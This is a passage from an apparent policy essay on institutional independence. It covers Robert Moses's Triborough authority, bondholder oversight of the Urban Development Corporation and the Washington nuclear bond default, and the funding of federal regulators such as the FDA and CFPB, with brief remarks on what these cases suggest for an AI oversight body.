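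The Joint Committee's monopoly made such objections unlikely. Once Holifield had approved Seaborg's letter in 1965, no other committee had the access or authority to demand the missing figures. Splitting the commission did not solve this problem by itself, because the new regulator still answered to the Joint Committee until 1977. A rival committee might have exposed the censorship in Shaw's office, but unless the commission was also split, Shaw could still have underfunded safety research.

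An AI oversight body could have the same weaknesses if its leaders had to help American developers stay ahead of foreign rivals while also deciding whether those developers' models were safe to release. If the body classified its test results and only one committee could read them, the public would depend on its members wanting to find problems.

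## How much of Robert Moses's power came from law

The Atomic Energy Commission kept much of its freedom because the legislators who oversaw it shared its aims. Robert Moses held state office for 44 years and city office for 34, under six governors and five mayors, without ever winning an election. He also had powerful friends, but people usually explain his independence by his skill at drafting laws. They say he wrote laws that gave him jobs nobody could take away and an income nobody could cut off, and that elected officials noticed too late. If this explanation is right, better-drafted laws could have prevented his independence.

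### What the law gave him

Moses learned to write statutes in the 1920s while working for Governor Alfred E. Smith, who called him "the best bill drafter in Albany". According to the London Review of Books, Moses wrote the bill for the Long Island State Park Commission so that the commission's president served a longer term than the governor. The president could lose the post only after detailed charges of misconduct and a formal public hearing. Smith then appointed Moses president of the commission.

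Moses also built roads without controlling the highway department. State and federal engineers ran ordinary highways, so he wrote his parks posts to include the power to build recreational routes and access roads inside parks. The historian Owen Gutfreund explains in Ballon and Jackson's book that Moses then created long, thin parks with roads running through them, following a precedent from Westchester County.

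Moses also benefited from Triborough's protection against removal, since a mayor could not dismiss a board member just for disliking the member's plans. The New York State Senate's *Removal of authority members* (2014) contains today's general rule for authorities, which also entitles the member to a copy of the charges and a hearing on at least ten days' notice.

Fixed terms delay a new mayor's control of an authority's board. Suppose a three-member board has six-year terms, with one ending every two years. A mayor who takes office just after a predecessor filled a seat must wait two years to choose one member and four years to choose a majority. By then the mayor's own term is over. But Moses stayed at Triborough for 34 years, longer than any fixed term, because mayors kept reappointing him.

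Moses ran the authority before he became its chairman. The lawyer Nathan Burkan was chairman when Moses joined, but Jazz Age Lawyer's *The Little Flower* describes Moses as the chief executive in practice from the start. When steelmakers and their workers' union complained that the authority had bought about $19,000 worth of German steel, Moses left Burkan to defend the purchase. The Times Union listed Moses in 1936 as "secretary and chief executive officer". The statute gave power to the whole board, and the other two members could have outvoted him, but they chose to let him run the authority.

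Holding several posts helped Moses more. After the Second World War he held 11 at once, according to City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. Triborough's current statute still lets public officials keep their other jobs while serving on its board. Moses could represent both sides in a negotiation. In 1939 critics feared that a bridge he wanted would spoil Battery Park, at the southern tip of Manhattan. Mayor Fiorello La Guardia announced that the problem was over because Moses, who was both parks commissioner and Triborough's chairman, "took that objection out himself".

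### Why politicians kept him

An early attempt to remove Moses shows how much the law protected him. In 1934 he ran for governor as a Republican, attacked President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal and lost. The Public Works Administration, run by Harold Ickes, was paying for most of the Triborough Bridge. According to Time's *Spitework*, Moses revealed that Ickes had asked La Guardia three times to take him off the bridge board. Ickes then barred city officials from also running projects that his agency funded in the same city. The order apparently affected only Moses. The New York Herald Tribune's *Ickes Refuses To Modify His Ban on Moses* (1935) reported that Ickes stood by the order after talking to the president.

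Moses refused to resign from either post, newspapers and civic groups protested, and Ickes eventually gave way. When Moses's first term on the board ended, La Guardia took legal advice and reappointed him, according to The Brooklyn Daily Eagle. La Guardia had a good legal reason to refuse Ickes, since hostility to the New Deal was not a ground for dismissal. But he could have let the term run out and chosen someone else without giving a reason. Public opinion and the mayor's need for a finished bridge probably did more than the statute to keep Moses in office.

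Moses was popular because he built things people could use. *"Stuffed Shirts" or Progressive Reformers* (Hirsch, 2017) describes how city dwellers who enjoyed his Long Island parks showed their approval at elections, which made politicians more willing to support him. As the city's parks commissioner, he used federal relief money to build 255 playgrounds and 17 pools. Eleven very large pools and the Triborough Bridge opened in the summer of 1936, the year before La Guardia ran for re-election. The Bronx-Whitestone Bridge opened three months early and under budget.

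Mayors also needed someone who could bring in federal money. During the Depression, New York City received a seventh of all spending by the Works Progress Administration, the main federal relief employer. From 1956 the federal government paid 90 per cent of the cost of interstate highways, and Moses's staff and consultants knew how to prepare plans that federal engineers would accept.

### Caro's argument

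Caro argues in *The Power Broker* (1974) that the legal design mattered mainly because Moses could turn it into political power. Triborough had money that no legislature had voted, and reporters could not read its files. By Caro's count, it paid about $1 million a year in fees that Moses could direct to people with influence: $250,000 to public relations advisers, $250,000 to lawyers and $500,000 in insurance commissions. Banks, building unions and contractors also gained from his projects and lobbied for them.

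The closed files also prevented newspapers from checking Moses's claim that he never made deals, so the newspapers repeated it for decades. A mayor who opposed Moses therefore faced both a public that admired him and many of the mayor's own political backers. On the day Robert Wagner became mayor in 1954, Moses pushed an appointment form across Wagner's desk. Wagner signed it because, in Caro's account, he could not risk letting Moses resign.

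If Caro is right, elected officials' formal approval of what Moses built proves little. They had the legal power to refuse, but using it would have done them too much harm. Caro also thinks that Moses was personally honest about money, and that he replaced graft with rewards politicians could accept legally.

Caro found that the people who received the fees fought for Moses year after year. But Moses would naturally have hired people who already supported him, and many politicians wanted new roads without being paid to support them. The fees probably strengthened his coalition, but the records cannot show how much of it they created.

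### Replies from Moses and the revisionists

Moses answered on 26 August 1974 in a 23-page statement. *We Live in a Motorized Civilization* (Boeing, 2024) transcribes it from a photocopy in the parks department's archive. Most of the statement is abuse, but it includes one important claim, that his parks, parkways and bridges all had official approval, "and in New York City with the consent of the Board of Estimate". The board included the mayor and the borough presidents. Moses also denied the charges of patronage and said he had never controlled any money that could have paid for mass transit. Caro replied the same day that his book was based on 522 interviews and had 83 pages of notes.

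The Cross-Bronx Expressway shows how little the need for the board's consent constrained Moses. In 1953 he wanted to clear a stretch of the Bronx where about 1,400 families lived. The borough president, James Lyons, proposed a route through a strip of parkland and a bus terminal instead. According to a passage on the website for Robert Caro's *The Power Broker*, Moses's route required demolishing 159 buildings that housed 1,530 families, while the alternative required demolishing the terminal and six buildings that housed 19 families. Moses threatened to abandon the road. The board postponed its decision, and Wagner, then a candidate for mayor, promised residents that he would consider the other route. A year later, the board approved Moses's route.

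The board could make Moses wait, and he was right that it had the final say. But it had approved the road in sections, and by 1953 both ends were complete. Refusing the middle would have left two expensive roads that did not meet. Moses gained this advantage by building the ends first, which any official in charge of a long road could have done, with or without a public authority.

Ballon and Jackson argue that Moses's work looks less exceptional beside what other American cities did. Los Angeles built 900 miles of highways. Detroit's voters chose roads over public transport in the 1920s, and Newark built more public housing per resident than New York did. Federal programmes rewarded all these cities for the same kinds of project. In the same book, the historian Robert Fishman adds that Moses used press releases and brochures to make himself look more powerful than he was, and that he often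 trimmed projects to satisfy objectors.

The London Review of Books criticises Jackson for treating high property prices as proof that Moses left the city healthy. This is a reasonable objection to Jackson's praise, but it does not affect the comparison with other cities. If cities without a Triborough also built expressways and cleared slums, New York would probably have done so without one. The comparison is much weaker evidence about who would have chosen the routes or how quickly anyone would have finished them.

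City Journal argues that Moses mostly carried out other people's plans. In 1929 a privately organised committee of prominent New Yorkers published the *Regional Plan of New York and Its Environs*, which proposed 2,548 miles of roads, including the routes of the later Cross-Bronx and Brooklyn-Queens expressways. More than 1,500 people from 528 civic groups attended its launch, and the mayor, Governor Roosevelt and President Hoover all praised it. Moses had asked the committee's chairman for $750 in 1923 to finish a survey of Staten Island, but he was not on the plan's long list of advisers.

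This is good evidence that he did not impose highways on an unwilling city. But a line on a regional map leaves many decisions open, including which side of a street to demolish and whether to find the tenants new homes. Supporters of the plan could also oppose Moses's version of it. George McAneny, who had served on the plan's board, helped lead the campaign against the Battery bridge ten years later.

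### Doig's view of the Port Authority

The Port Authority is a useful comparison because it became powerful without Moses. Gotham Center's *Philip Mark Plotch and Jen Nelles, Mobilizing the Metropolis* calls political scientist Jameson Doig's *Empire on the Hudson* (2001) the definitive history of the agency. In an earlier book, Danielson and Doig sorted public agencies by who sat on their boards and who funded them.

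| Independence | Board or leadership | Money | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Mostly private citizens | Mostly the agency's own tolls and rents | Port Authority |
| Moderate | Partly officials with other government jobs | Mostly the agency's own | New Jersey Housing Finance Agency |
| Limited by money | Mostly private citizens | Largely from other governments | Metropolitan Transportation Authority |
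| Low | A head who answers to an elected official | The general budget | New Jersey Department of Transportation |

The Port Authority paid its staff well, and many stayed for most of their careers. Danielson and Doig thought well of the staff and, like Edelstein, valued the agency's freedom from patronage. They credited the Port Authority with skilful financial management and effective planning, but also thought that agencies with one narrow task tend to ignore the harm they do outside it.

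Moses's talent is also hard to separate from his legal position. Independent agencies attract people who like power and know how to use it, because such people can achieve more there than in a department. If Moses had needed to ask for an appropriation every year, he might have looked for a different job.

Because Triborough had toll income, Moses did not have to give up legal powers in return for permission to borrow, as New York's Urban Development Corporation did. The corporation had a forceful leader, Edward Logue, and strong legal powers, but too little income of its own. The state let it override local zoning and building codes. In 1973 it tried to build low- and moderate-income housing in wealthy suburbs in Westchester County, and residents objected to their legislators. The corporation urgently needed the legislature to authorise $500 million in bonds, so it gave up its power over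 suburban zoning in return. It collapsed financially two years later.

### The bridge and the expressway he could not build

In January 1939, Moses announced the Brooklyn-Battery Bridge in place of a planned tunnel. According to Hirsch, he did so because the bridge would cost $41.2 million instead of $83.8 million, carry six lanes instead of four, and avoid the conditions that came with federal money. La Guardia and Brooklyn's borough president backed it within days.

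The bridge's opponents included McAneny, the Manhattan borough president Stanley Isaacs, and the lawyers Albert Bard and C. C. Burlingham. They expected heavy traffic, lower property values and a ruined view of the skyline from the harbour. Moses called McAneny "an extinct volcano". The War Department then refused permission, saying the bridge would threaten national security, and the city got its tunnel.

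Caro saw this as evidence that the city had lost control of Moses and needed Washington to restrain him. But the mayor wanted the bridge, so the case does not show whether he could have stopped it. Paying for the project with tolls did not protect Moses from a veto by an official outside the city. President Roosevelt disliked Moses, so defence may not have been the only reason for the refusal. Hirsch argues that federal officials would never have intervened without the local campaign, which seems likely but is hard to prove.

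The Lower Manhattan Expressway is a better test, because this time the opposition reached the city's own elected officials. The 1929 plan included one highway across lower Manhattan and another across midtown. Moses's downtown route along Broome Street would have destroyed blocks of historic cast-iron buildings and parts of Little Italy and Chinatown, and the writer Jane Jacobs and her neighbours successfully opposed it.

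They had learned from an earlier fight, in which Greenwich Village residents stopped Moses from running a road through Washington Square Park. City Journal credits resident Shirley Hayes with seeing that pleading with Moses was useless and that it was better to pressure the officials who had to approve his plans. The midtown road also needed other officials' approval. In 1956 Moses's deputy George Spargo listed two obstacles to the road. The Board of Estimate had already turned it down, and "We have no funds". Moses told him to hurry anyway, adding that he didn't expect to be around forever.

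Moses had much the same legal powers in these fights as when the board approved the Cross-Bronx, but voters, and then officials, had since turned against highways through crowded neighbourhoods. He did better with toll crossings in the same years, completing the Throgs Neck and Verrazzano-Narrows bridges. But his proposed bridge across Long Island Sound, from Oyster Bay to Westchester, also failed.

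### How Rockefeller removed him

By 1960 a scandal over his housing programme had weakened Moses, and he gave up several city posts to run the 1964 World's Fair. About two years later, Governor Nelson Rockefeller wanted his brother Laurance to replace Moses as head of the State Council of Parks. Moses threatened to resign from that post and several other parks jobs, much as he had with Wagner. Rockefeller accepted the resignations, and the press hardly protested. The rules against dismissing Moses did not protect him because he had offered to resign.

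Moses still had Triborough. John Lindsay, who became mayor in 1966, tried to fold it into a regional transport agency and use its tolls to support the subways. Friedman explains that Triborough's contracts with its bondholders prevented this, and quotes Caro's remark that none of Lindsay's lawyers "appeared ever to have heard of bond covenants". This is the clearest case of the law protecting Moses, because a hostile mayor could not take Triborough from him even after he had lost most of his popularity and many of his other posts.

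Rockefeller succeeded with a similar plan in 1968. He won Moses's tacit support by promising that Triborough would keep its autonomy, according to the London Review of Books. The legislature put Triborough under the new Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), and Moses lost control of it.

The bondholders were a more serious obstacle. Their trustee, Chase Manhattan Bank, sued over the merger and then settled, so no court decided whether the merger broke the state's promises to investors. The bank's president was David Rockefeller, another of the governor's brothers. Friedman adds that the family controlled Chase, which made the bank unusually free of outside influence. A governor with no relative at the bank might have faced years of litigation.

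The merger left Triborough's bonds, tolls and corporate existence in place but changed who ran it. Under the current law, which the New York State Senate publishes, Triborough's 17 board members are the chairman and members of the MTA, and the MTA's chairman is also Triborough's chief executive. MTA members serve six-year terms, and the governor appoints some on the recommendation of the mayor or suburban county executives. Anyone who leaves the MTA's board also leaves Triborough's, so nobody can build a separate base of power there as Moses did.

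### What he could have done without the legal design

Moses's work as parks commissioner is the best guide to how powerful he would have been without Triborough. The parks department had no tolls or revenue bonds, but with federal money and La Guardia's support he built hundreds of playgrounds and became famous. He would probably still have been a powerful official for a decade or more. Most of his highways would probably exist too, since planners, voters and the federal government all wanted them, though the city might have built them more slowly and on some different routes.

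The toll surpluses, the fees Moses paid to allies, and his ability to keep Triborough's files closed all depended on the legal design. Without these advantages, he would have found it harder to keep his reputation for staying out of politics, and a mayor could have refused him at less risk. He would also probably have lost power soon after 1960, when his popularity had faded and only the contracts with bondholders still protected his position.

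Moses's legal protection from removal mattered less than is commonly thought. It may have helped La Guardia resist Ickes, but a mayor could still decline to reappoint Moses, and the legislature could still reorganise his authority. The legal form of a public authority was also not enough to give someone else his power. Randolph's *Robert Moses, Builder, Left Behind His Power Tool* counted about 640 authorities in New York decades after Moses's fall, but few of them had a source of income like the Triborough Bridge, which 11.2 million vehicles crossed in its first year.

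## Whether investors acted as a check on borrowing

An authority with less income than Triborough has to work harder to convince investors that it can repay a loan. Some defenders of authorities therefore argue that politicians can safely leave them alone, since lenders have money at stake and should watch an authority more closely than voters would.

### What lenders watch

The law professor Clayton Gillette argues carefully for this view in *Can Public Debt Enhance Democracy?* (2008). One voter gains almost nothing from studying an authority's accounts, but a bank that holds $50 million of its bonds has good reason to study them. If voters and the bank both want competent management, the bank's scrutiny protects the voters too.

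Gillette's main example is medieval Genoa, which was spending 90 per cent of its ordinary income on interest. In 1407 its creditors formed an association, the Casa di San Giorgio, which exchanged the debt for shares, collected taxes and paid for much of the government. It made the city's finances more stable and sometimes forgave debts when Genoa was in difficulty. But its 11,000 shareholders included most of the city's households, so harsh terms would have hurt the lenders themselves. The association could also torture tax evaders and sentence them to death.

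Most of a modern authority's bondholders live elsewhere and never use its bridges. They care about coverage, reserves and construction costs, because these determine whether they get their money back. Suppose an authority has a net income of $15 million a year and owes lenders $10 million, and its bond covenants require coverage (the ratio of the two) of at least 1.3. It could waste $1 million a year and still have coverage of 1.4. It could also choose a road that displaces 1,000 families over one that displaces 50, if both cost the same and bring in the same tolls. Lenders would have little reason to object to either decision. They would have more reason to object if the authority cut its tolls or paid for a bus service that lost money.

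Gillette acknowledges that lenders and citizens may want different things. Lenders can also protect themselves without monitoring borrowers, by charging more interest or by spreading their money among many borrowers. Richard Schragger, in *Citizens versus bondholders*, is more sceptical. He owns bonds from several cities and authorities, and says he pays little attention to how they are run. Gillette answers that banks, insurers and rating agencies monitor borrowers on behalf of small investors, though he accepts that some of these firms make their money by selling bonds.

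### Bonds with only a moral promise behind them

By 1960 New York was close to the limit on what it could borrow for housing without another referendum. *A Retrospective of Redevelopment* (2011) describes how the legislature avoided one by creating the Housing Finance Agency, an authority that issued "moral obligation" bonds. Rents alone were too uncertain to support ordinary revenue bonds, so the agency kept reserve funds for its bondholders. Investors expected the legislature to refill a reserve if it ran down, but because no law could compel later legislators to do so, the state had no legal debt for voters to approve. The agency could still borrow even though voters rejected five proposals for state-financed housing between 1962 and 1965.

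Suppose an agency borrows $100 million for apartments, owes $7 million a year and keeps another $7 million in reserve. After running costs, the rents bring in only $5 million a year. The agency takes the missing $2 million from the reserve, which runs out in the fourth year. Legislators must then find $2 million a year or let the agency default.

Bondholders cannot sue the state for the money, but a state that refuses to pay may find it harder to borrow again. Bond Case Briefs' *Nonpayment on Bonds Would Have Consequences for Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the example of Rhode Island, which had backed a $75 million bond for a video game company that went bankrupt. In 2013 the state considered not paying, then paid to protect its credit rating. This pressure makes moral obligation bonds fairly safe, but it weakens the case for relying on lenders as overseers, because an investor who expects the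 state to step in has less reason to ask whether the apartments will pay for themselves.

### The Urban Development Corporation

The Housing Finance Agency studied each project at length and tended to refuse risky ones in poor neighbourhoods. Governor Rockefeller wanted a bolder authority to build there, and in April 1968, days after Martin Luther King was assassinated, the legislature created the Urban Development Corporation. It could raise up to $2 billion, according to Time. Within two years it had plans for more than 45,000 homes. Spotlight on Poverty's *Out of a National Tragedy, a Housing Solution* says the corporation had built 33,000 homes in 110 developments by 1975.

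The corporation was supposed to take on projects that cautious lenders avoided and also become self-supporting. *Nelson Rockefeller's Pill*, an article in the Washington Monthly, cites a report that many of its projects would need three to 11 years of steady rent increases to cover their costs. Moody's, one of the two main rating agencies, questioned the corporation's revenue forecasts, and banks threatened to stop lending. New York had also repealed its covenant with the Port Authority's bondholders in 1974. Because the state had broken that binding promise, lenders had less reason to trust its nonbinding moral commitment to the corporation's bondholders.

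The federal government had meanwhile frozen new housing subsidies. In February 1975 the corporation defaulted on more than $100 million of debt, and its president, Edward Logue, had to resign. *Debt & New York's Public Authorities* (Stern and Rubenstein, 1998) calls the corporation the first major municipal borrower to default since the Depression and says private lenders shut out the whole state "virtually overnight". The state rescued the corporation, which left taxpayers with much of the cost of its mistakes. Other authorities that used moral obligation bonds also lost credit, and New York City came close to receivership.

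A state commission investigated. *A Retrospective of Redevelopment*, which relies heavily on the commission's report, blames the corporation for starting too many projects too quickly and says supervision was poor both inside and outside the corporation. In 1976 the state passed a law to curb moral obligation borrowing and also set up a board to approve some authorities' projects.

Lenders eventually disciplined the corporation by cutting off its money, but by then it had committed itself to thousands of homes. The corporation survived by becoming what a newspaper later called "a cautiously run real-estate enterprise". It moved from low-income housing towards commercial projects on valuable land. This made repayment more likely, but the corporation gave up much of the work the legislature had created it to do.

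### Five reactors in Washington State

Public utilities in Washington State formed the Washington Public Power Supply System in 1957 to build power stations. It had completed only a small hydroelectric plant and a steam plant when it began building five nuclear reactors in the 1970s.

The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells electricity from dams, agreed to cover the debt on the first three reactors but could not do the same for the last two. Instead, 88 public utilities in seven states signed "take-or-pay" contracts, which required them to pay for the reactors even if neither produced any electricity. The utilities did not have to start paying until the reactors were finished or a set date in 1988 arrived, unless the Supply System cancelled the reactors first. In the meantime, the Supply System borrowed more to pay the interest on its earlier bonds. The reactors brought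 in no income that investors could compare with the debt payments, so investors had to rely on the contracts.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of investment markets, later examined the bond sales. Its *Staff Report on the Investigation in the Matter of Transactions in Washington* (1988) shows how costs and interest rates rose for the last two reactors.

| Date of estimate | Estimated cost of both reactors | Interest cost at the next bond sale |
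|---|---|---|
| January 1977 | $3.6 billion | 5.93% |
| July 1979 | $5.3 billion | 7.69% |
| July 1980 | $7.6 billion | 9.5% |
| November 1980 (not disclosed) | $9.9 billion | 11.83% and 12.44% |
| May 1981 | $11.8 billion | No further sales |

Interest rates were rising for everyone, but investors came to demand higher rates from the Supply System than from similar high-yield borrowers. Moody's and its main competitor, Standard and Poor's, still kept their ratings at A1 and A+, both fairly strong, through all 14 bond sales.

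The Supply System hid some of the worst news. Its managers set "tight but attainable" budgets because they thought larger ones would encourage overspending. In 1980 they estimated that the new budgets for the five reactors had only a 20 per cent chance of being high enough, but they did not tell people who bought bonds for the last two reactors that July. When the Supply System sold bonds for the first reactor in August, it disclosed that the odds were low because Bonneville, which needed realistic figures to set its electricity prices, had asked it to. Bonneville, a public agency that would have to pay the bills, got more information out of the Supply System than the lenders did.

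That October, the utilities' committee privately asked for a study of slowing or ending the last two projects. In November, a quick review raised the estimated cost of all five reactors by $4.4 billion. The managing director rejected the estimate and ordered staff to keep it confidential.

### How investors responded

Some professional investors saw trouble early. After a tour of the reactors in late 1979, an analyst at the investment firm T. Rowe Price judged the bonds too risky to count as investment grade and sold the firm's holdings. Insurance companies also bought fewer of the bonds. From April 1980, the Supply System received only one bid at each auction of bonds for the last two reactors.

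But other buyers replaced them. Unit investment trusts, which sell small investors shares in a fixed collection of bonds, eventually held about a quarter of the debt. The trusts competed to offer high returns, and few put more than 7.5 per cent of their money into these bonds. At that share, bonds paying 2 percentage points more than the rest of a trust's holdings would raise its overall return by 0.15 points, and a total loss on them would reduce its value by 7.5 per cent. Spreading the risk was sensible for each trust, but it gave none of them a strong reason to investigate the bonds.

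The underwriters, which bought the bonds from the Supply System and resold them, did not investigate its disclosures either. They argued that the law did not require it and that nobody in the industry did it at competitive auctions. Howard Sitzer, an analyst at the underwriter Merrill Lynch, visited the Supply System in January 1981. He later told colleagues that Bonneville might be unable to take over the last two reactors, which could end the projects and leave the utilities with an excessive burden. He published nothing about the Supply System until after construction had stopped, but the Los Angeles Times' *WPPSS Probe Ends With No Charges Filed* still describes his report as one of the first public warnings.

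The rating agencies relied mainly on what the Supply System told them. When a Moody's analyst planned a visit in March 1980, the Supply System and the utilities rehearsed their presentations because they feared a lower rating. Moody's kept the rating and wrote in its next report that the need for the reactors' power appeared "greater than ever", although forecasts of demand had been falling for years.

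On 29 May 1981 the managing director announced the new cost estimate and recommended halting construction. The underwriters said they could sell more bonds only if the utilities began paying half the interest, and too many utilities refused. The Supply System cancelled both reactors in January 1982. Lenders had finally forced a decision, but by then the Supply System had borrowed $2.25 billion, as much as it had originally estimated both reactors would cost. One was 16 per cent complete and the other 11 per cent.

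### The ruling that voided the contracts

The utilities now owed money for reactors that would never run, and many refused to pay. On 15 June 1983, in *Chemical Bank v. Washington Public Power Supply System*, the Washington Supreme Court freed 28 of the state's cities and utility districts from having to pay. They were responsible for about 68 per cent of the Supply System's costs. State law let them buy electricity or own power stations, but under these contracts they owned nothing and might receive no electricity. The court held that they had no power to guarantee someone else's project on those terms. Later rulings released the other utilities.

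The decision was controversial. A dissenting judge thought that earlier Washington cases supported the contracts, and Degginger (1984) argued in *Chemical Bank v. Washington Public Power Supply System* that the court had read the utilities' powers too technically. But the Supply System's lawyers had good reason to doubt the contracts were safe. Some of Bonneville's industrial customers had warned them that a similar contract amounted to a loan guarantee. The lawyers had brought test cases or sought new laws to settle doubts about earlier projects, but did neither this time. They told investors that 72 of the 88 contracts were valid, without explaining that they had also examined the other 16 and would not vouch for them.

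The Supply System defaulted on the full $2.25 billion, then the largest payment default in municipal bond history. Small investors across the country were among those who lost money. The trade newspaper The Bond Buyer, which the SEC Historical Society quotes, called the default "as much a failure of Wall Street as it is of the Supply System". Bondholders sued, and some defendants had agreed to settle by September 1988. That month the SEC closed its investigation without charging anyone. It cited the difficulty of assigning blame, the cost of a case and the fact that many of the disclosure failures had not directly caused the default.

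By contrast, Bonneville kept paying the debt on all of the first three reactors, about $6.2 billion of bonds, even though the Supply System had finished only one of them by 1988. Bonneville's customers, rather than the bondholders, bore the cost of the two unfinished reactors.

Gillette later argued that courts should generally make bondholders, not residents, bear the loss when a local government cannot pay, because lenders would then watch borrowers more carefully. Schragger agrees that bondholders should bear the loss but doubts that this would do much to prevent financial trouble. The Supply System's history partly supports both views. Its lenders had little reason to fear a loss while the contracts looked secure, but many could not have found the hidden cost estimates.

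### How often authorities default

These two cases are famous because they went so badly, so they are weak evidence of how often authorities fail. The SEC Historical Society puts the default rate for all municipal borrowers at 0.7 per cent for the troubled years from 1972 to 1983. Moody's, in a study covering 53 years, warns that a single default may reflect one borrower's peculiarities rather than a wider trend. The Port Authority kept up its payments throughout the dispute over its covenant. The Housing Finance Agency used the same kind of bonds as the Urban Development Corporation but chose its projects much more cautiously.

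The low default rate is good evidence that most public borrowers manage their debts prudently, but weaker evidence that lenders make them do so. Schragger finds it puzzling that defaults are so rare when neither bondholders nor citizens seem to watch closely. Default figures also miss failed projects whose debts somebody else pays. Rhode Island's video game company and Bonneville's two unfinished reactors were expensive failures, but the bondholders received their money.

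### When lenders help the public

Lenders oversee a project best when they would lose money if it failed and can see honest estimates of its costs and income. They may then refuse to finance a bridge that too few drivers would use, which also protects the public from paying for it. Officials can also learn from how lenders behave. By 1980, the Supply System's rising interest costs and lack of competing bidders should have prompted legislators to demand the internal budget estimates.

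A guarantee from taxpayers or electricity customers weakens investors' check on borrowing, because lenders can get their money back even if the project fails. Stronger covenants can also let lenders' interests determine public policy. The Port Authority's bondholders had good financial reasons to want a limit on loss-making trains. But commuters might reasonably have accepted slightly riskier bonds in return for better service, and lenders should not make that choice for them.

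A public authority that borrowed to build data centres for AI would face the same problem. Its lenders would check whether customers had contracted to buy enough compute for the authority to repay its bonds, but they would have little reason to ask whether those customers were training dangerous models.

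## Federal regulators with their own income or protected leaders

Most regulators do not borrow, so they have no bondholders to monitor them or to sue when a legislature changes their founding law. Several federal regulators still have income outside annual appropriations, and until 2026 many had leaders whom the president could dismiss only for stated causes. Triborough had both protections. Because federal regulators have had one, both or neither, comparing them makes it easier to judge what each protection does.

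### Who controls the money

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, comes closest to a toll-funded authority. It earns interest on the government bonds it holds and charges commercial banks for services such as clearing payments. This income covers the costs of its twelve regional banks, which in turn fund its Board of Governors. Together they spend roughly $7 billion a year without a vote in Congress. But the Fed has to hand its profits to the Treasury, so it can't build up a surplus as Triborough did. When its costs overtook its income in fiscal 2023, it stopped those payments and kept operating.

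Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010 to enforce the rules on mortgages, credit cards and other household loans. Each quarter its director decides how much money is "reasonably necessary", and the Federal Reserve must transfer that amount, up to a yearly cap. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2026), the Fed has no control over the bureau, and the law bars the appropriations committees from reviewing the transfers. The cap was originally 12 per cent of the Fed's 2009 expenses, adjusted for rising pay. Under that formula, the cap was $785 million in fiscal 2024.

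The Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges reactor owners yearly fees and bills applicants by the hour. But Congress sets the commission's budget and the fees offset most of it, so collecting more in fees would not give the commission more to spend. In fiscal 2025 the budget was about $944 million, and fees covered more than four-fifths of it.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a budget of about $7 billion, nearly half of it from the companies it regulates. In fiscal 2026, the fee for an application to sell a new drug was about $4.7 million if the application included clinical data. Congress first authorised drug fees in 1992 and has renewed them every five years since. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate what the fees will pay for and how quickly the agency should work. The current law expires in September 2027.

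| Regulator | Who sets the amount | Who decides how to spend it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Its own Board | The Board and the regional banks | Congress, by changing the law |
| CFPB | The director, up to a legal cap | The director | The director, by not asking, or Congress, by changing the law |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Congress, every year | The commission, within its appropriation | Congress, every year |
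| FDA | Congress, every year, with fees based on a five-year agreement | The agency, but drug fees must go to drug review | Congress, every year or by letting the fees lapse |

Extra income does less for a regulator than it did for Triborough. In the earlier example, $10 million a year let a toll authority borrow $132 million and build something that brought in more income. A regulator with another $10 million a year can hire 50 inspectors at $200,000 each, but they usually bring in no money it can spend freely. Even the consumer bureau's penalties go into a separate fund, mainly for victims. The bureau could save unspent transfers, and by April 2025 it had $350 million in reserve, nearly half of what it had requested for fiscal 2024. The reserve could only postpone a shortage.

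### Fees and deadlines at the FDA

A regulator that collects fees from the companies it regulates might become too eager to please them. The best evidence is about the FDA, though most of it concerns the deadlines that came with the fees.

The fees paid for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted targets for how quickly it reviewed applications. From the late 1990s it aimed to act on 90 per cent of standard applications within ten months and 90 per cent of priority ones within six. It could meet a deadline by rejecting a drug, so the targets never required it to approve anything. But missing too many deadlines would have made the fees harder to renew.

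The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Evan James Zucker and the physician Jerry Avorn, studied the effects in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). They found that approvals bunched up in the last weeks before the deadlines, then compared drugs approved in the final two months with those approved at other times.

| Later problem | Odds ratio as first published | 95 per cent confidence interval |
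|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued at least one dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means that if 1 in 50 of the other drugs were withdrawn, about 1 in 10 of the deadline drugs would be. The intervals are very wide because the FDA and manufacturers rarely withdraw a drug for safety reasons.

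FDA staff led by the economist Clark Nardinelli replied in the same journal, reporting errors in the study's data and arguing that the link did not hold up after they corrected them. Carpenter and his colleagues then published results from corrected data and still found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Because so few drugs were withdrawn, moving two or three from one group to the other can change an odds ratio a great deal, so the original figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect. A larger study by Carpenter and three other political scientists, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), again found both the bunching and the higher rate of later problems.

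Another possible explanation is that risky drugs take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often. Neither study could rule this out, because nobody assigns drugs to deadlines at random. But if this were the only explanation, drugs approved after their deadlines should have done at least as badly.

The deadlines may have done some harm, but faster reviews also brought useful drugs to patients sooner. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the fee law had saved well over 100,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn had taken about 56,000 at the very most. On those figures the law was worthwhile, though the FDA might have made fewer mistakes if its targets had allowed more time for hard cases.

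A regulator can come under pressure to hurry even if it hasn't negotiated its fees with the industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges by the hour, so a thorough review costs the applicant more, and reactor developers complain to Congress. Congress responded with a 2024 law that cut the rate for advanced reactor applicants from about $320 an hour to less than half that. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months.

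### The Supreme Court's ruling on the consumer bureau

The consumer bureau did not depend on the companies it regulated or on a yearly vote in Congress for its funding. Two trade associations representing payday lenders, which make small, expensive, short-term loans, challenged a rule the bureau had issued in 2017. They argued that the bureau had no lawful funding for writing rules, because the Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under "Appropriations made by Law". A federal appeals court agreed in 2022.

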